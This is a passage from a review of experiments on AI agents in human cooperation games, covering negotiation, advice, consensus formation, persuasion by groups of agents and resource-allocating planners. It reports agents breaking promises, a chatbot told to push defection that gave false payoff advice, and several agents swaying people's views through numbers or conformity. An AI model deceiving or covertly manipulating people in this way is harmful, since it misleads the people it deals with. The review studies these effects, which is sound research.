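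| Fair | Mostly cooperated, sometimes broke a promise | −0.11 (within chance) | −0.07 (within chance) |
| Selfish | Mostly defected, often broke promises | −0.97 | −0.46 |

The difference between the agents came after people had agreed to cooperate, when they decided whether to keep their word. The selfish agents persuaded people to agree to cooperate about as often as humans did. Better messages can't explain why the fair agents did best, because participants rated the cooperative agents' messages more highly than the fair agents'.

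Wang and colleagues think the fair agents succeeded because they behaved as people do, generally cooperating but holding back when they expected a bad deal. Experts who read the agents' reasoning attributed most of the agents' broken promises to a fear of being exploited or ending up with less than their partner. Participants were also paid to guess how many others had cooperated, and they guessed higher for fair agents than for human partners. For cooperative agents, opinion was split between returning the agents' kindness and taking advantage of it. These guesses predicted participants' own choices better than anything else in the survey.

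The evidence that breaking promises itself increased cooperation is weaker. Participants cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises, but the researchers didn't assign promise-breaking separately from persona, so the pattern may largely reflect differences between the three personas. A broken promise also couldn't work as a punishment, because the two partners chose at the same time and never met again.

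Money can't explain the gap between the fair and the cooperative agents either. Defecting earned a participant 10 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperated and 30 more if the partner defected, so participants had the least to gain by defecting against the cooperative agents, which they exploited more. More likely, people feel free to exploit a machine that never defends itself. The gap was smaller among participants who weren't sure that their partner was a machine, which fits this explanation.

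Participants broke their promises even to the fair agents more often than they did to humans, but these agents made up for it by securing more agreements.

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people chatted with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and played a Prisoner's Dilemma with it over many rounds, without knowing when the game would end. Here too, cooperation began near the level that an earlier experiment had found between humans, but it did not rise with experience as it had in that experiment. Other differences between the two studies, besides the partner, may explain part of the gap.

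### When the leader sends ChatGPT's message

A leader can also have an AI system write messages to followers. In *Coordination and Leadership*, Bigoni and Paoli (2023) registered an experiment at the University of Bologna to test whether followers respond differently when an AI system writes the leader's message.

They used the minimum effort game, in which each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 3. Each player's earnings rise with the lowest effort in the group and fall with her own effort. If the others all choose 3, a player earns most by choosing 3 too, but if one of them chooses 0, any effort she makes is wasted. Unlike in the public goods game, a follower has no reason to free-ride. She only has to believe that the others will follow too, so a convincing message could be enough.

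In *Coordination and Leadership* (Paoli, 2023), a leader who had already played the game once wrote a message urging four newcomers to choose the highest effort. The leader then saw ChatGPT's message for the same task and sent one of the two. The newcomers knew whether the leader or ChatGPT had written the message they received. In the analysis plan, Paoli hypothesised that they would make less effort, and expect less from each other, if ChatGPT had written it.

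No results seem to have been published. The registry entry, last updated in January 2026, marks the experiment as completed but lists no paper or public data.

The results would need careful reading because the leaders chose which text to send. Those who sent their own may have been better writers, and followers may have thought less of a leader who let ChatGPT write the message. The researchers planned to have other people rate the messages without knowing who wrote them, which would help account for differences in writing quality but not for followers' opinions of the leader. Assigning the two kinds of message at random would solve both problems.

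### Advice from people and chatbots

Advice from an AI system makes people more cooperative, but advice from another person seems to work better. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, tested both in three games, whose rules are in their 2024 appendix to an earlier version of the paper. The first was a stag hunt, in which two players earned 100 tokens each if both cooperated. A player who chose the safe option was sure of 50, and one who cooperated alone got nothing. The second was a two-player public goods game. The third was a dictator game, in which one player divided 100 tokens with another who had no say.

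Babin and Chauhan report that advice from either a human or an AI made people more prosocial. Advice raised the probability of the cooperative choice in the stag hunt by 14%, contributions to the public good by 19% and gifts in the dictator game by 8%. People who received human advice behaved more prosocially than those who received AI advice. Players also preferred human advice and were willing to pay more for it.

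People who had just played wrote advice about norms and gave specific suggestions, while the chatbots reasoned about risk and strategy. A player who wants to know what others consider right learns more from the human advice. In at least part of the experiment, however, players chose whose advice to see, and those who wanted to hear from a person may already have been more sociable.

A chatbot's advice can also make people less cooperative. In *AI Advice and Cooperation* (Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra, 2024), 500 Americans played a Prisoner's Dilemma once with another person. Most of them first had four minutes to talk to a chatbot instructed to promote either cooperation or defection. Only some participants knew which option their own and their partner's chatbots favoured.

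Among participants who didn't know the chatbot was biased, the one that promoted defection lowered cooperation, while the one that promoted cooperation had no clear effect on choices. Both changed what people expected their partner to do. Participants who knew about the bias also shifted toward the chatbot's advice, in both their choices and their expectations, although the researchers had thought they would ignore it.

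They may have had good reason to follow the advice. Each informed participant knew that her partner was hearing the same advice, so a recommendation to cooperate gave her reason to expect cooperation from her partner. Many people cooperate when they think the other player will. A shared adviser may therefore work partly by changing what people expect of each other, as a human leader's example does. Some of the advice was false, however. One chatbot told a player that cooperating would maximise her earnings, although defecting earned more whatever her partner did.

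### When others may be using AI

Atella-Suri and Kube, at the University of Bonn, found that AI can lower cooperation even when no agent takes part in the game and nobody sees its advice. Participants played a public goods game and then a version of the minimum effort game, once each, in groups of four. The main comparison was between two sets of about 80 people who were not allowed to use AI. One set knew that everyone in their group was under the same ban, and the other knew that some members of their group might be using AI.

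| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, out of 20 tokens | 9.53 | 7.39 | 22% |
| Effort, out of 20 hours | 12.62 | 10.40 | 18% |

The fall in effort surprised the researchers, who had expected AI users to look more calculating. They thought this would discourage contributions but encourage effort, since a calculating player can see that everyone does best when all choose the maximum. In their version of the game, a player earned 20 minus her own hours plus 1.6 times the fewest hours anyone in the group gave. Four players who each give 20 hours earn 32 each, but a player who gives 20 while someone else gives none earns nothing, so even a small doubt about one other member is enough to make high effort look foolish.

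An agent's message may help or harm a group depending on which company's model wrote it. The researchers put the same decisions to two AI models 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 cases and making no effort in 81. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything in 54 cases and making full effort in 95.

Participants also felt less close to members who might use AI (5 compared with 6.2 on an 11-point scale), and they thought groups with such members had lower standards for how much people should contribute. Atella-Suri and Kube can't tell which of these changes, if any, caused the drop.

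The evidence for the drop is borderline. A standard two-sided test on the published averages gives p-values of about 0.07 for contributions and 0.05 for effort. *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas* (Shen, Karpus and colleagues, 2025) found no significant change in overall cooperation when only one of two players had an AI assistant, although players without one saw their assisted partners as colder and more competitive.

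The Bonn result is also hard to reconcile with Mutzner and colleagues' result. A loss of 2.14 tokens out of 20 is equivalent to about 11 out of 100, which is larger than any effect of the AI label consistent with their data. But in Bonn, any or all of the other three members might have been using AI, while in the other experiment only one of the other members was an AI. The Bonn participants also decided only once and never saw how the others behaved.

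### Agents that copy people

A computer simulation suggests that agents should answer cooperation with cooperation instead of giving unconditionally. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) used simulated players, not human participants. Each player was defined only by a probability of cooperating, and players who earned more passed theirs on over thousands of generations. The researchers replaced some of the players' neighbours with agents and compared three policies for those agents.

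Under the first policy, the agents always cooperated. Total contributions rose because the agents contributed, but the players didn't become any more cooperative. Under the second, the players controlled the agents and evolved to make them contribute, but became no more willing to contribute themselves. The players' behaviour changed only under the third policy, in which the agents copied them.

The arithmetic explains why. Suppose a player has k neighbours, and the game multiplies each contribution by r before splitting it among all k + 1. A player who contributes 1 gets back r/(k + 1), so contributing pays only if r is at least k + 1, or 5 in a group of five. Agents that always cooperate make everyone richer by the same amount whether or not the player contributes, so this threshold stays where it is. But if a share ρ of the neighbours copies the player, her contribution brings in ρk more,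 and it pays when

r ≥ (k + 1) / (ρk + 1)

In a group of five, the threshold falls from 5 to about 1.7 when half the neighbours are copying agents, and to 1 when all of them are.

Michigan State University's *Can AI make society less selfish?*, a press release about the study, refers to "human players", which could suggest that people took part, but the players were simulated. It also cautions that the results don't transfer directly to the real world. Unlike the simulated players, many real people contribute at a loss and respond to what others give, so a generous agent could influence them even though it had no effect in the simulation.

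Neither the copying agents nor Wang and colleagues' fair agents cooperate unconditionally. In the simulation, however, a contribution earns money because the copying agents match it, whereas cooperating with a fair agent always cost the participant points. The copying agents are also followers, which change behaviour by making it profitable for someone else to lead.

One such follower would not have made contributing profitable in Mutzner and colleagues' game. If one of the four players had been a bot that copied a participant exactly, contributions would have had to be doubled for that participant to break even, but the researchers multiplied them by only 1.5. The matching bot they used gave even less incentive, because it followed the group's average instead of any one person.

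## Can agents shape what a group agrees on without being in charge?

Agents can change what a group agrees on even as ordinary members. Chen, Liu, Hu and Li report the most detailed experiment on this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. They neither presented their agents as leaders nor told them to lead. But when agents made up three quarters of a group, the group settled on the agents' description, and the people in it liked the result less.

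Unlike Chen and colleagues' agents, an agent can also hold an official role in a discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a language model summarised the discussion and nudged quiet members in three-person groups that were choosing a job candidate. These groups exchanged more messages of agreement.

### The description game

Each group had 24 members, a mix of people and agents running on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can interpret images. All of them saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the members at random. Each partner wrote one English sentence describing the figure, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were.

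The score determined what participants earned, so they earned more by describing the figure as the next partner would. No description was more correct than another. Because partners changed every round, a description could become the group's convention only by spreading from pair to pair.

The 127 participants came from Chinese universities. They knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents, if any, were in their group. The agents received the rules and an instruction to earn as many points as possible.

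The researchers measured agreement using software that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. They compared the final sentences of every pair of members and averaged the similarities, so a group whose members all wrote the same sentence would score about 1.

| Agents in the group | People | Final agreement | Change from the all-human group | Pairs with one person and one agent |
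|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – | 0% |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% | 23% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% | 46% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% | 52% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% | 39% |

With three agents, the group agreed more than the all-human group did. The agents moved further towards the people's way of describing the figure than the people moved towards theirs, although this could be chance with so few agents. With 8 or 12 agents, agreement fell, and the people moved further than the agents did. With 18 agents, agreement recovered, but the group converged on the agents' way of describing it.

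Part of the dip in the middle may come from how the score is calculated. It averages over all pairs, so a group that splits into a human camp and an agent camp scores low even if each camp agrees within itself. Mixed pairs are most common at the middle shares (last column).

People and language models also seem to have trouble converging with each other. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that pairs of people developed a shared way of speaking, as did pairs of AI systems, but mixed pairs consistently failed to. Mixed pairs failed even when the researchers had prompted the model to write like a human and people couldn't reliably tell it was an AI, so a dislike of machines can't be the whole reason.

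### Whose words and whose ideas

A group can take its vocabulary from one set of members and its ideas from another, so Chen and colleagues measured the two separately. For vocabulary, they took the words that appeared in every one of the last five rounds. They went back to the round in which each word first appeared and counted who used it during three rounds from then on. They then adjusted for the number of agents and people in the group:

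word score = (agents' uses ÷ agents' share of the group) / (agents' uses ÷ agents' share + people's uses ÷ people's share)

A score of 0.5 means agents and people used the word equally often relative to their numbers, and a score of 1 means only agents used it. The score for the whole vocabulary is the average of the word scores, with common words given more weight.

To measure influence on ideas, the researchers used software to group sentences by the objects, qualities and relations they mentioned, so two sentences could count as the same idea despite different wording. They then made the same calculation for each idea that lasted and divided the idea score by the word score. A ratio above 1 means agents influenced the group's ideas more than their influence on its vocabulary would suggest, while a ratio below 1 means they mostly influenced its vocabulary.

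With eight agents, the word score was 0.61 and the ratio 0.60, giving an idea score of about 0.36. The paper describes the word score as agents contributing 60.7% of the final words, but by its own formula, the score means that each agent used the lasting words early about one and a half times as often as each person did. The people in this group still had more than their share of influence over its ideas.

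The ratio rose to 1.24 with 12 agents and 1.27 with 18. In the group with 18, the idea score reached its maximum, so people had made almost no early use of the ideas that lasted. Chen and colleagues think words spread first because even a few agents independently keep producing the same terms, whereas replacing people's ideas takes many agents that all favour the same ones.

### From a rabbit to a list of shapes

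The group with three agents and the group with 18 reached about the same level of agreement, but on very different descriptions. With three agents, the typical words included "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, they were "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

| Feature of the final descriptions | 3 agents | 18 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison to something real (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Figure treated as a whole, not as parts (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.35 |
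| Figure shown doing something (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Concreteness of the words (1 to 5) | 2.99 | 2.72 |
| Ideas per ten words | 5.42 | 5.32 |

A language model rated the first three features, and ratings from two other models showed the same differences. The loss of analogies is by far the largest change, while the drop in ideas per ten words is too small to matter much.

Chen and colleagues argue that the geometric descriptions are worse conventions, because earlier research found that people remember concrete words better and communicate more efficiently with a compact label such as "rabbit". They didn't test this, for example by bringing in newcomers to see which convention was easier to learn. But people in the group with 18 agents agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents, and tended to think AI had done more to shape it.

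### Why the agents' description spread

The same model wrote all the agents' sentences, so in the first round, before anyone had seen a partner's sentence, these resembled each other far more than the people's did. A group with many agents therefore began with a large cluster of similar descriptions.

The agents' wording was fairly stable from the start, whereas people experimented and then settled down. The researchers measured adoption, or how much each member moved towards a partner's wording, and persistence, or how closely each sentence resembled the member's own previous one. In the first 20 rounds, people adopted more from their partners than agents did. Between the first and second halves of the game, people's persistence rose by 0.143 and the agents' by only 0.059.

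Agents can shape what a group agrees on without any one of them leading it. With 18 agents in the group, a person meets an agent in about 31 of the 40 rounds, and with three agents in only about five. When different partners keep giving a person much the same description, that person earns more by using it too. The influence came more from the agents' number and similarity than from any outstanding individual. Agents and people did not differ significantly in their average estimated influence on other members, although a few agents stood out in the groups with 12 and 18 agents.

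People were also somewhat reluctant to adopt descriptions they thought came from an AI. After the game, the researchers showed participants nine of their own rounds and asked whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. On a five-point scale, people were about 0.46 points less willing when they took the partner for an AI, after allowing for other differences between the descriptions. They were more willing when the description was close to the group's average. In the group with 18 agents, however, people were 0.88 points more willing to adopt a description when they took the partner for an AI.

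Chen and colleagues conclude that people at first resist agents and then yield to conformity, the pull to agree with the rest of the group. This fits the data, but participants had to guess which partners were AI, so a dry list of triangles may have led them both to guess that a partner was AI and to resist it. The evidence for yielding also comes from comparing groups with few agents and groups with many, not from following the same people over time. Only six people were in the group where resistance disappeared.

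### More stubborn, more accommodating and weaker agents

To test whether persistence causes influence, the researchers changed the agents in groups that had eight of them. They told the agents in one group to imitate their partners' phrasing, and those in another to keep their own wording as stable as possible. In a third group, they used a smaller model from the same family.

| Agents in the group of 24 | Final agreement | Ratio of idea score to word score |
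|---|---|---|
| 8, no added instruction | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| 8, told to imitate partners | no clear change | 0.34 |
| 8, told to keep their wording | 0.483 | 1.30 |
| 8, smaller model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

The stubborn agents gained influence over the group's ideas, but the group agreed less. The accommodating agents lost influence over ideas without increasing agreement. With the smaller model, the group agreed more than the all-human group did. Chen and colleagues say this model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, which left the people free to agree among themselves. The weaker model therefore interfered less with the group, so agents may affect groups more as models improve.

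There were only enough participants for one group in each of the eight conditions, but the statistical tests treat each group member as a separate observation. Two all-human groups might easily differ by 8%, so the 8% gain of the group with three agents over the all-human group is weak evidence that a few agents help.

The dip is better supported than the recovery, because all four groups with 8 or 12 agents of the stronger model ended with low agreement, while the recovery at 18 agents comes from a single group. The shares at which the pattern changes are probably specific to this game, which used one figure, one family of models and Chinese participants writing in English. It also paid participants only for similarity, whereas members of a real committee usually care which wording is chosen, and they know who is speaking.

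### Three agents against one person

People may also move towards a group of agents when agreeing earns them nothing. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 British and American participants each discussed two statements with three GPT-4o agents. One was a factual claim, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and the other was a value judgement, for example on whether customers must always leave a tip. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100 before the discussion and after each of its four rounds.

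For some participants, all three agents argued throughout against the participant's first opinion. For others, two agents agreed with the participant and one dissented. For the rest, one agent dissented at first, and the other two joined it in the third and fourth rounds.

The table shows the average change over the four rounds, calculated from Lee and Lee's statistical model. Distance moved counts any change of opinion, in either direction. Net shift is how far people ended up moving towards the opposite view, and is negative if they hardened their own.

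| Question and agents | Distance moved | Net shift to the opposite view | Gain in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, all three opposed | 31 | 12 | 16 |
| Factual, one dissenter | 24 | 13 | 10 |
| Factual, growing minority | 18 | 3 | 20 |
| Value, all three opposed | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Value, one dissenter | 11 | −2 | 8 |
| Value, growing minority | 11 | −5 | 9 |

On factual questions, people facing a unanimous majority of agents changed their views more than people facing a growing minority did in every round, and more than people facing a lone dissenter did in the last two rounds. But only 10 of the 41 people facing a unanimous majority were always closer to the agents' view than they had been at the start. Seven were always further from it, and 24 were sometimes closer and sometimes further.

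Three agents on the same side were not clearly better than one at changing people's minds. The net shift towards the opposite view was about as large with one dissenter as with three opponents, and no difference in net shift between the conditions was statistically reliable. People switched sides at least once in 46% of cases with a unanimous majority, 26% with a lone dissenter and 37% with a growing minority, but these differences could also be due to chance.

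Confidence rose in every condition, and by the last round people who had watched the minority grow were more confident about the factual question than those who had faced a lone dissenter. In a shorter report on the experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even without new information. All three agents ran on the same model, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had each looked into the matter.

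On value questions, opinions moved equally little in all three conditions, and only about one participant in ten ever changed sides. That makes sense, since other people's agreement is some evidence on a factual question, such as one about koalas, but hardly any on a value question, such as one about tipping.

Participants trusted the agents less when they were unanimous than when one dissented, and some suspected the agents were following a script. Lee and Lee credit the dissenter for the higher trust, but participants may simply have liked being agreed with. The trust scores average the dissenter with the two agents that sided with the participant, and the dissenter scored slightly lower than those two.

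Three opposing agents also present more arguments than one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of the extra arguments. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by giving all 93 participants the same arguments, from one, three or five agents. The participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games. When the agents disagreed with them, people who heard the arguments from three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who heard them from one agent moved 0.16 points away.

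Five agents had no greater effect than three, and some participants pushed back against them. The difference between one and three agents appeared on only one of the two topics. With about 30 people in each condition, this is modest evidence that being outnumbered influences people independently of the arguments they hear. It suggests that an operator could gain influence by splitting one agent into three.

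### When it pays to be different

Steady agents don't always pull people towards them. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied a game in which people do better by avoiding the crowd. In each of 40 rounds, 20 players chose between two identical roads. A trip took 20 + 4n minutes, where n was the number of players on that road. An even split therefore gave everyone a 60-minute trip, while a player alone on a road took only 24 minutes.

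Before each choice, players saw a message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before and warning that many drivers were expected to switch to it. In groups made up entirely of GPT-5.4 mini agents, nearly all the agents responded to the warning by staying on the crowded road, day after day, and their trips averaged about 96 minutes. All-human groups that read the same message split almost evenly between the roads, and their trips averaged 62 minutes.

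The researchers then ran 24 mixed rooms, eight for each number of agents. Participants knew that some players were AI-controlled but not how many. Each participant's bonus depended on their own travel time.

| Agents among 20 players | Average trip, everyone | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | How often people took the less crowded road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min | 65% |
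| 10 | 62 min | 57 min | 67 min | 83% |
| 15 | 71 min | 44 min | 80 min | 91% |

In rooms with only humans, people took the previously less crowded road 51% of the time. In rooms with agents, which almost never took that road, people chose it more often as the rounds went on. With 15 agents, the share of people who chose it rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten.

People adjusted to keep the split between the roads close to even when there were 5 or 10 agents, but they couldn't when there were 15. If all 15 agents take one road, the best the five people can do is take the other, and the trip then takes the agents 80 minutes and the people 40. The observed travel times were close to these.

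As in the description game, the agents had influence because they made similar choices and rarely changed them, so the people did most of the adjusting. Whether people copied the agents or avoided them depended on which brought the higher reward. People didn't need to know how many agents there were to be influenced by them. Their average guess for the share of agents was between 63% and 69%, whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%.

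Ezaki and colleagues are cautious about claiming that the number of agents caused the differences between rooms. They filled the rooms that needed the most people first, so participants who arrived later were more likely to end up with many agents. Their main test gives a p-value of 0.0039 for the rise in imbalance, but it assumes that the eight sets of rooms were independent, and some sets shared a recruitment period. When the researchers treated those sets as linked, the p-value rose to 0.0625 or 0.25, depending on the grouping. These were the lowest values the two checks could produce, so they neither confirm the result nor count against it. Technical and recruitment problems also left six of the 24 rooms incomplete, and the researchers decided how to complete them after seeing earlier results.

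These limits matter less for the rooms with 15 agents. The difference went in the same direction in all eight sets, and the agents' crowding onto one road accounts for almost all of the imbalance in those rooms. Arrival order also can't easily explain why people changed their choices during the game. It is less certain that other agents would have the same effect. The agents' prompt told them to think about how other drivers would react, while the instructions for people did not. In all-agent groups, the warning also led Claude Haiku and Gemini to avoid the emptier road more, but neither stuck to a single road as GPT-5.4 mini did.

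## What happens when an agent sets the terms for a group?

An agent that controls who deals with whom, or how much each person receives, can change what a group does without setting an example or arguing for anything. Agents with this kind of control have kept people cooperating in games where cooperation usually collapses. Their effects are clearer than those of bots that played as ordinary members of a public goods group. But an agent that arranges a group for the group's benefit acts on somebody's idea of what that benefit is, and few experiments have let participants decide whether they want such an agent.

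### Who deals with whom

The early experiments used scripted bots with very little power. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, gave groups of 20 a colouring puzzle. Each player chose one of three colours and could see only their direct neighbours' colours. Players earned more the sooner the group reached a state where no two neighbours shared a colour. Groups often got stuck in a position where no single player could reduce the number of clashes.

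The researchers replaced three players with bots, which also saw only their neighbours and could change only their own colour. The untrained bots picked whichever colour clashed least, but some picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. Bots that picked at random 10% of the time and held the best-connected positions cut the median time to a solution from 232 seconds to 103, partly because their random choices led the people around them to try something else. This was the only one of nine combinations of randomness and position that clearly beat the all-human groups, so luck may have inflated the gain.

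In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis let bots influence who was connected to whom. Each group had 16 people in a network. In each of 30 rounds, a player either cooperated, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or defected, paying and giving nothing. Everyone also had one bot as a neighbour. The bot could access nearby players' latest choices and offer its human neighbour the chance to make or cut a tie with another person, which the human could decline. The researchers tested three rules for these offers, each in eight groups.

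| What the bots offered | Cooperating in the first round | Cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Ties to make or cut, at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| New ties to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting ties to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Random offers were enough to stop the decline, so part of the benefit came from having more chances to change neighbours. Offers to cut ties to defectors did more, because people cooperate more when a larger share of their neighbours do. Offers of new ties to cooperators backfired because they helped defectors connect to people they could exploit. The groups that could cut off defectors happened to start lowest, which exaggerates their rise, but they finished highest. The effect persisted when participants knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

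In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues replaced the handwritten rules with a trained agent, which they call a social planner. It had access to the whole network and everyone's last choice, and each round it recommended ties to make or break, which players could refuse. The researchers trained it by trial and error, using reinforcement learning, on simulated players modelled on earlier participants. Its reward combined the players' earnings with the quality of its recommendations.

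The planner then worked with 13 groups of 16 people, who played for the same stakes per neighbour as in the 2020 experiment. Cooperation started at about 70% in all conditions. After 15 rounds, it had risen to 77.7% with the planner. It had fallen to 61.2% with a rule that separated defectors from cooperators, as the 2020 bots had done, to 57.0% with random recommendations, and to 42.8% in networks that never changed.

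The planner nearly always recommended linking cooperators to each other and cutting ties between defectors. Early in the game it also connected many defectors to cooperators, but later it separated the two groups more often. Defectors typically ended up with a few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators.

The bots in the 2020 experiment ruined cooperation by introducing defectors to cooperators, but they made no other kind of offer, whereas the planner also broke up groups of defectors and surrounded cooperators with one another. When McKee and colleagues turned the planner's pattern into a simple rule, new groups cooperated about as much as groups had with the planner. The rule recommended cutting a tie between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. Another version made networks about as dense but ignored how people played, and cooperation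 fell, so the number of ties alone can't explain the planner's success.

Money can't explain why people cooperated under the planner either. Defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so they had no financial reason to change. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and conformity made people cooperate.

### How many agents a network needs

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, derived mathematically that a network can contain too many helpful agents. They checked the result in simulations, without human participants. The agents sit at random positions in a fixed network, and the simulated individuals around them either cooperate or defect and tend to copy neighbours who earn more.

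Suppose each individual has k neighbours, and cooperating costs c and gives a neighbour b. If the agents cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, cooperation becomes more common than defection in the long run once the agents' share of the network exceeds

p = (k × c/b − 1) / (k − 1)

In the case the researchers plotted, k is 4 and c/b is 2/7, so the minimum share is about 5%. Even agents that don't affect anyone's earnings help cooperation once they make up 17% of the network, because they reduce contact between cooperators and defectors. Cooperation peaks when agents make up about 40 to 50% of the network. Above that share, they break up the clusters in which cooperators support one another and leave defectors with fewer cooperators to copy.

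The formula fits one result from the 2020 experiment, in which bots that copied their neighbour's last choice failed to stop the decline. Cooperating cost half of what it gave, and people began with about 5.4 neighbours, so the minimum share would be around 39%, but bots made up only about 18% of an average person's neighbours. The comparison is loose because people in that experiment could change who their neighbours were.

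The assumption that individuals copy high earners is harder to reconcile with the human evidence. Under McKee and colleagues' planner, cooperation rose even though defectors earned more than cooperators. If people had copied the highest earners, cooperation would have fallen. The prediction that an optimum exists is worth testing, but the 40 to 50% figure should not be used for a real group.

### Who receives what

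An agent that distributes money or goods influences people more directly than one that suggests connections. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested such an agent with a shared pool of 200 units. Each round, a "manager" divides units among four players, who decide how much to return and how much to keep as earnings. The returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can't exceed 200 and can't recover once it is empty.

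The agent saw the size of the pool and remembered how the game had gone. It could change only what each player received, including giving a player nothing. The researchers trained it on simulated players to maximise the total that the four players kept over the whole game. They compared it with simple rules that share out the entire pool every round, all of which follow one formula:

player i receives = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/C

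R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is what the player returned in the last round, and C is what all four returned. If w is 1, everyone gets an equal share. If w is 0, shares are proportional to what people returned. After studying the trained agent, the researchers also wrote a rule that makes w depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. The value of w falls to 0.32 when the pool holds 190 units and to 0.02 when it holds 168, so most of the pool goes to those who returned something.

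Suppose three players always return 80% of what they receive and the fourth, a free rider, returns nothing. All four get 50 units in the first round. The table shows the pool at the start of each round, with the free rider's share in brackets.

| Round | Equal shares | Proportional shares | Shares depend on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 (50) | 200 (50) | 200 (50) |
| 2 | 168 (42) | 168 (0) | 168 (1) |
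| 3 | 141 (35) | 188 (0) | 187 (11) |
| 4 | 119 (30) | 200 (0) | 197 (37) |
| 5 | 100 (25) | 200 (0) | 179 (4) |

With equal shares, the group returns 60% of the pool. This amount then grows by 40%, to 84% of the pool's previous size, so the pool shrinks by 16% every round. To keep it from shrinking, players would have to return at least 1/1.4 of the pool, or about 71%.

In this example, proportional sharing preserves the pool but permanently excludes one player, because someone who receives nothing has nothing to return. Any other player who keeps everything for a single round is also excluded, and if the last remaining player does this, the pool is gone.

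Under the third rule, the free rider gets another chance in round 3. If she returns 80% of her 11 units, the pool is full again in round 4 and all four players receive 50. If she keeps free riding, her share shrinks whenever the pool does, and the pool survives. But with these numbers she would keep about 20 units a round on average, compared with 10 if she behaved like the others. Because free riding still earns her more, the rule's success with four active players depends on how people react to being given another chance.

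In the first experiment, 40 groups of real players faced each of three simple rules, and another 40 faced the trained agent.

| Who set the shares | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Pool lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional rule | 60% | 0% |
| Trained agent | 65% | about 36% |

Players under the agent kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, which produced the highest earnings of the three simple rules. The total was also distributed more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2 with the agent and just under 0.4 with the proportional rule. But the agent was not clearly better than the half-and-half rule at keeping players active.

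Like the rule in the example, the agent was generous when the pool was full and strict when it was low. It typically gave defectors nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a larger offer. Its offers predicted players' later returns better than players' past returns predicted its offers, which suggests it was encouraging people to cooperate as well as rewarding them for it.

In a second experiment, the rule based on the size of the pool did about as well as the agent and left players more equal. Koster and colleagues then retrained the agent on the new data, after which it beat the rule on total earnings but still produced more inequality. In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings rose from game to game under the retrained agent and fell under the proportional rule. Players therefore didn't learn to exploit the agent as they became familiar with it, at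 least over about 80 rounds.

These experiments used a single pool and groups of four. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks where every member is also a local pool, so a planner must manage many overlapping exchanges.

### Who gets a score

An agent can also rate each member publicly and let the others react. Bai, Wei and Xue (2023) registered an experiment, *Endogenous AI-tocracy*, on AI-generated social scores at Wuhan University. Groups of four play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Two members have 40 tokens each and two have 20. In some groups the members rate one another's contributions, and in others a machine-learning model rates them. Everyone sees the resulting ranking. In one version, a low score also costs the player money.

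The researchers trained the model on ratings that earlier participants had given each other, so it is optimised to reproduce those participants' judgements rather than to raise contributions. If one player gives 20 of their 40 tokens and another gives all 20 of theirs, whether the model treats them alike depends on what the earlier participants thought was fair, and members of a new group may disagree.

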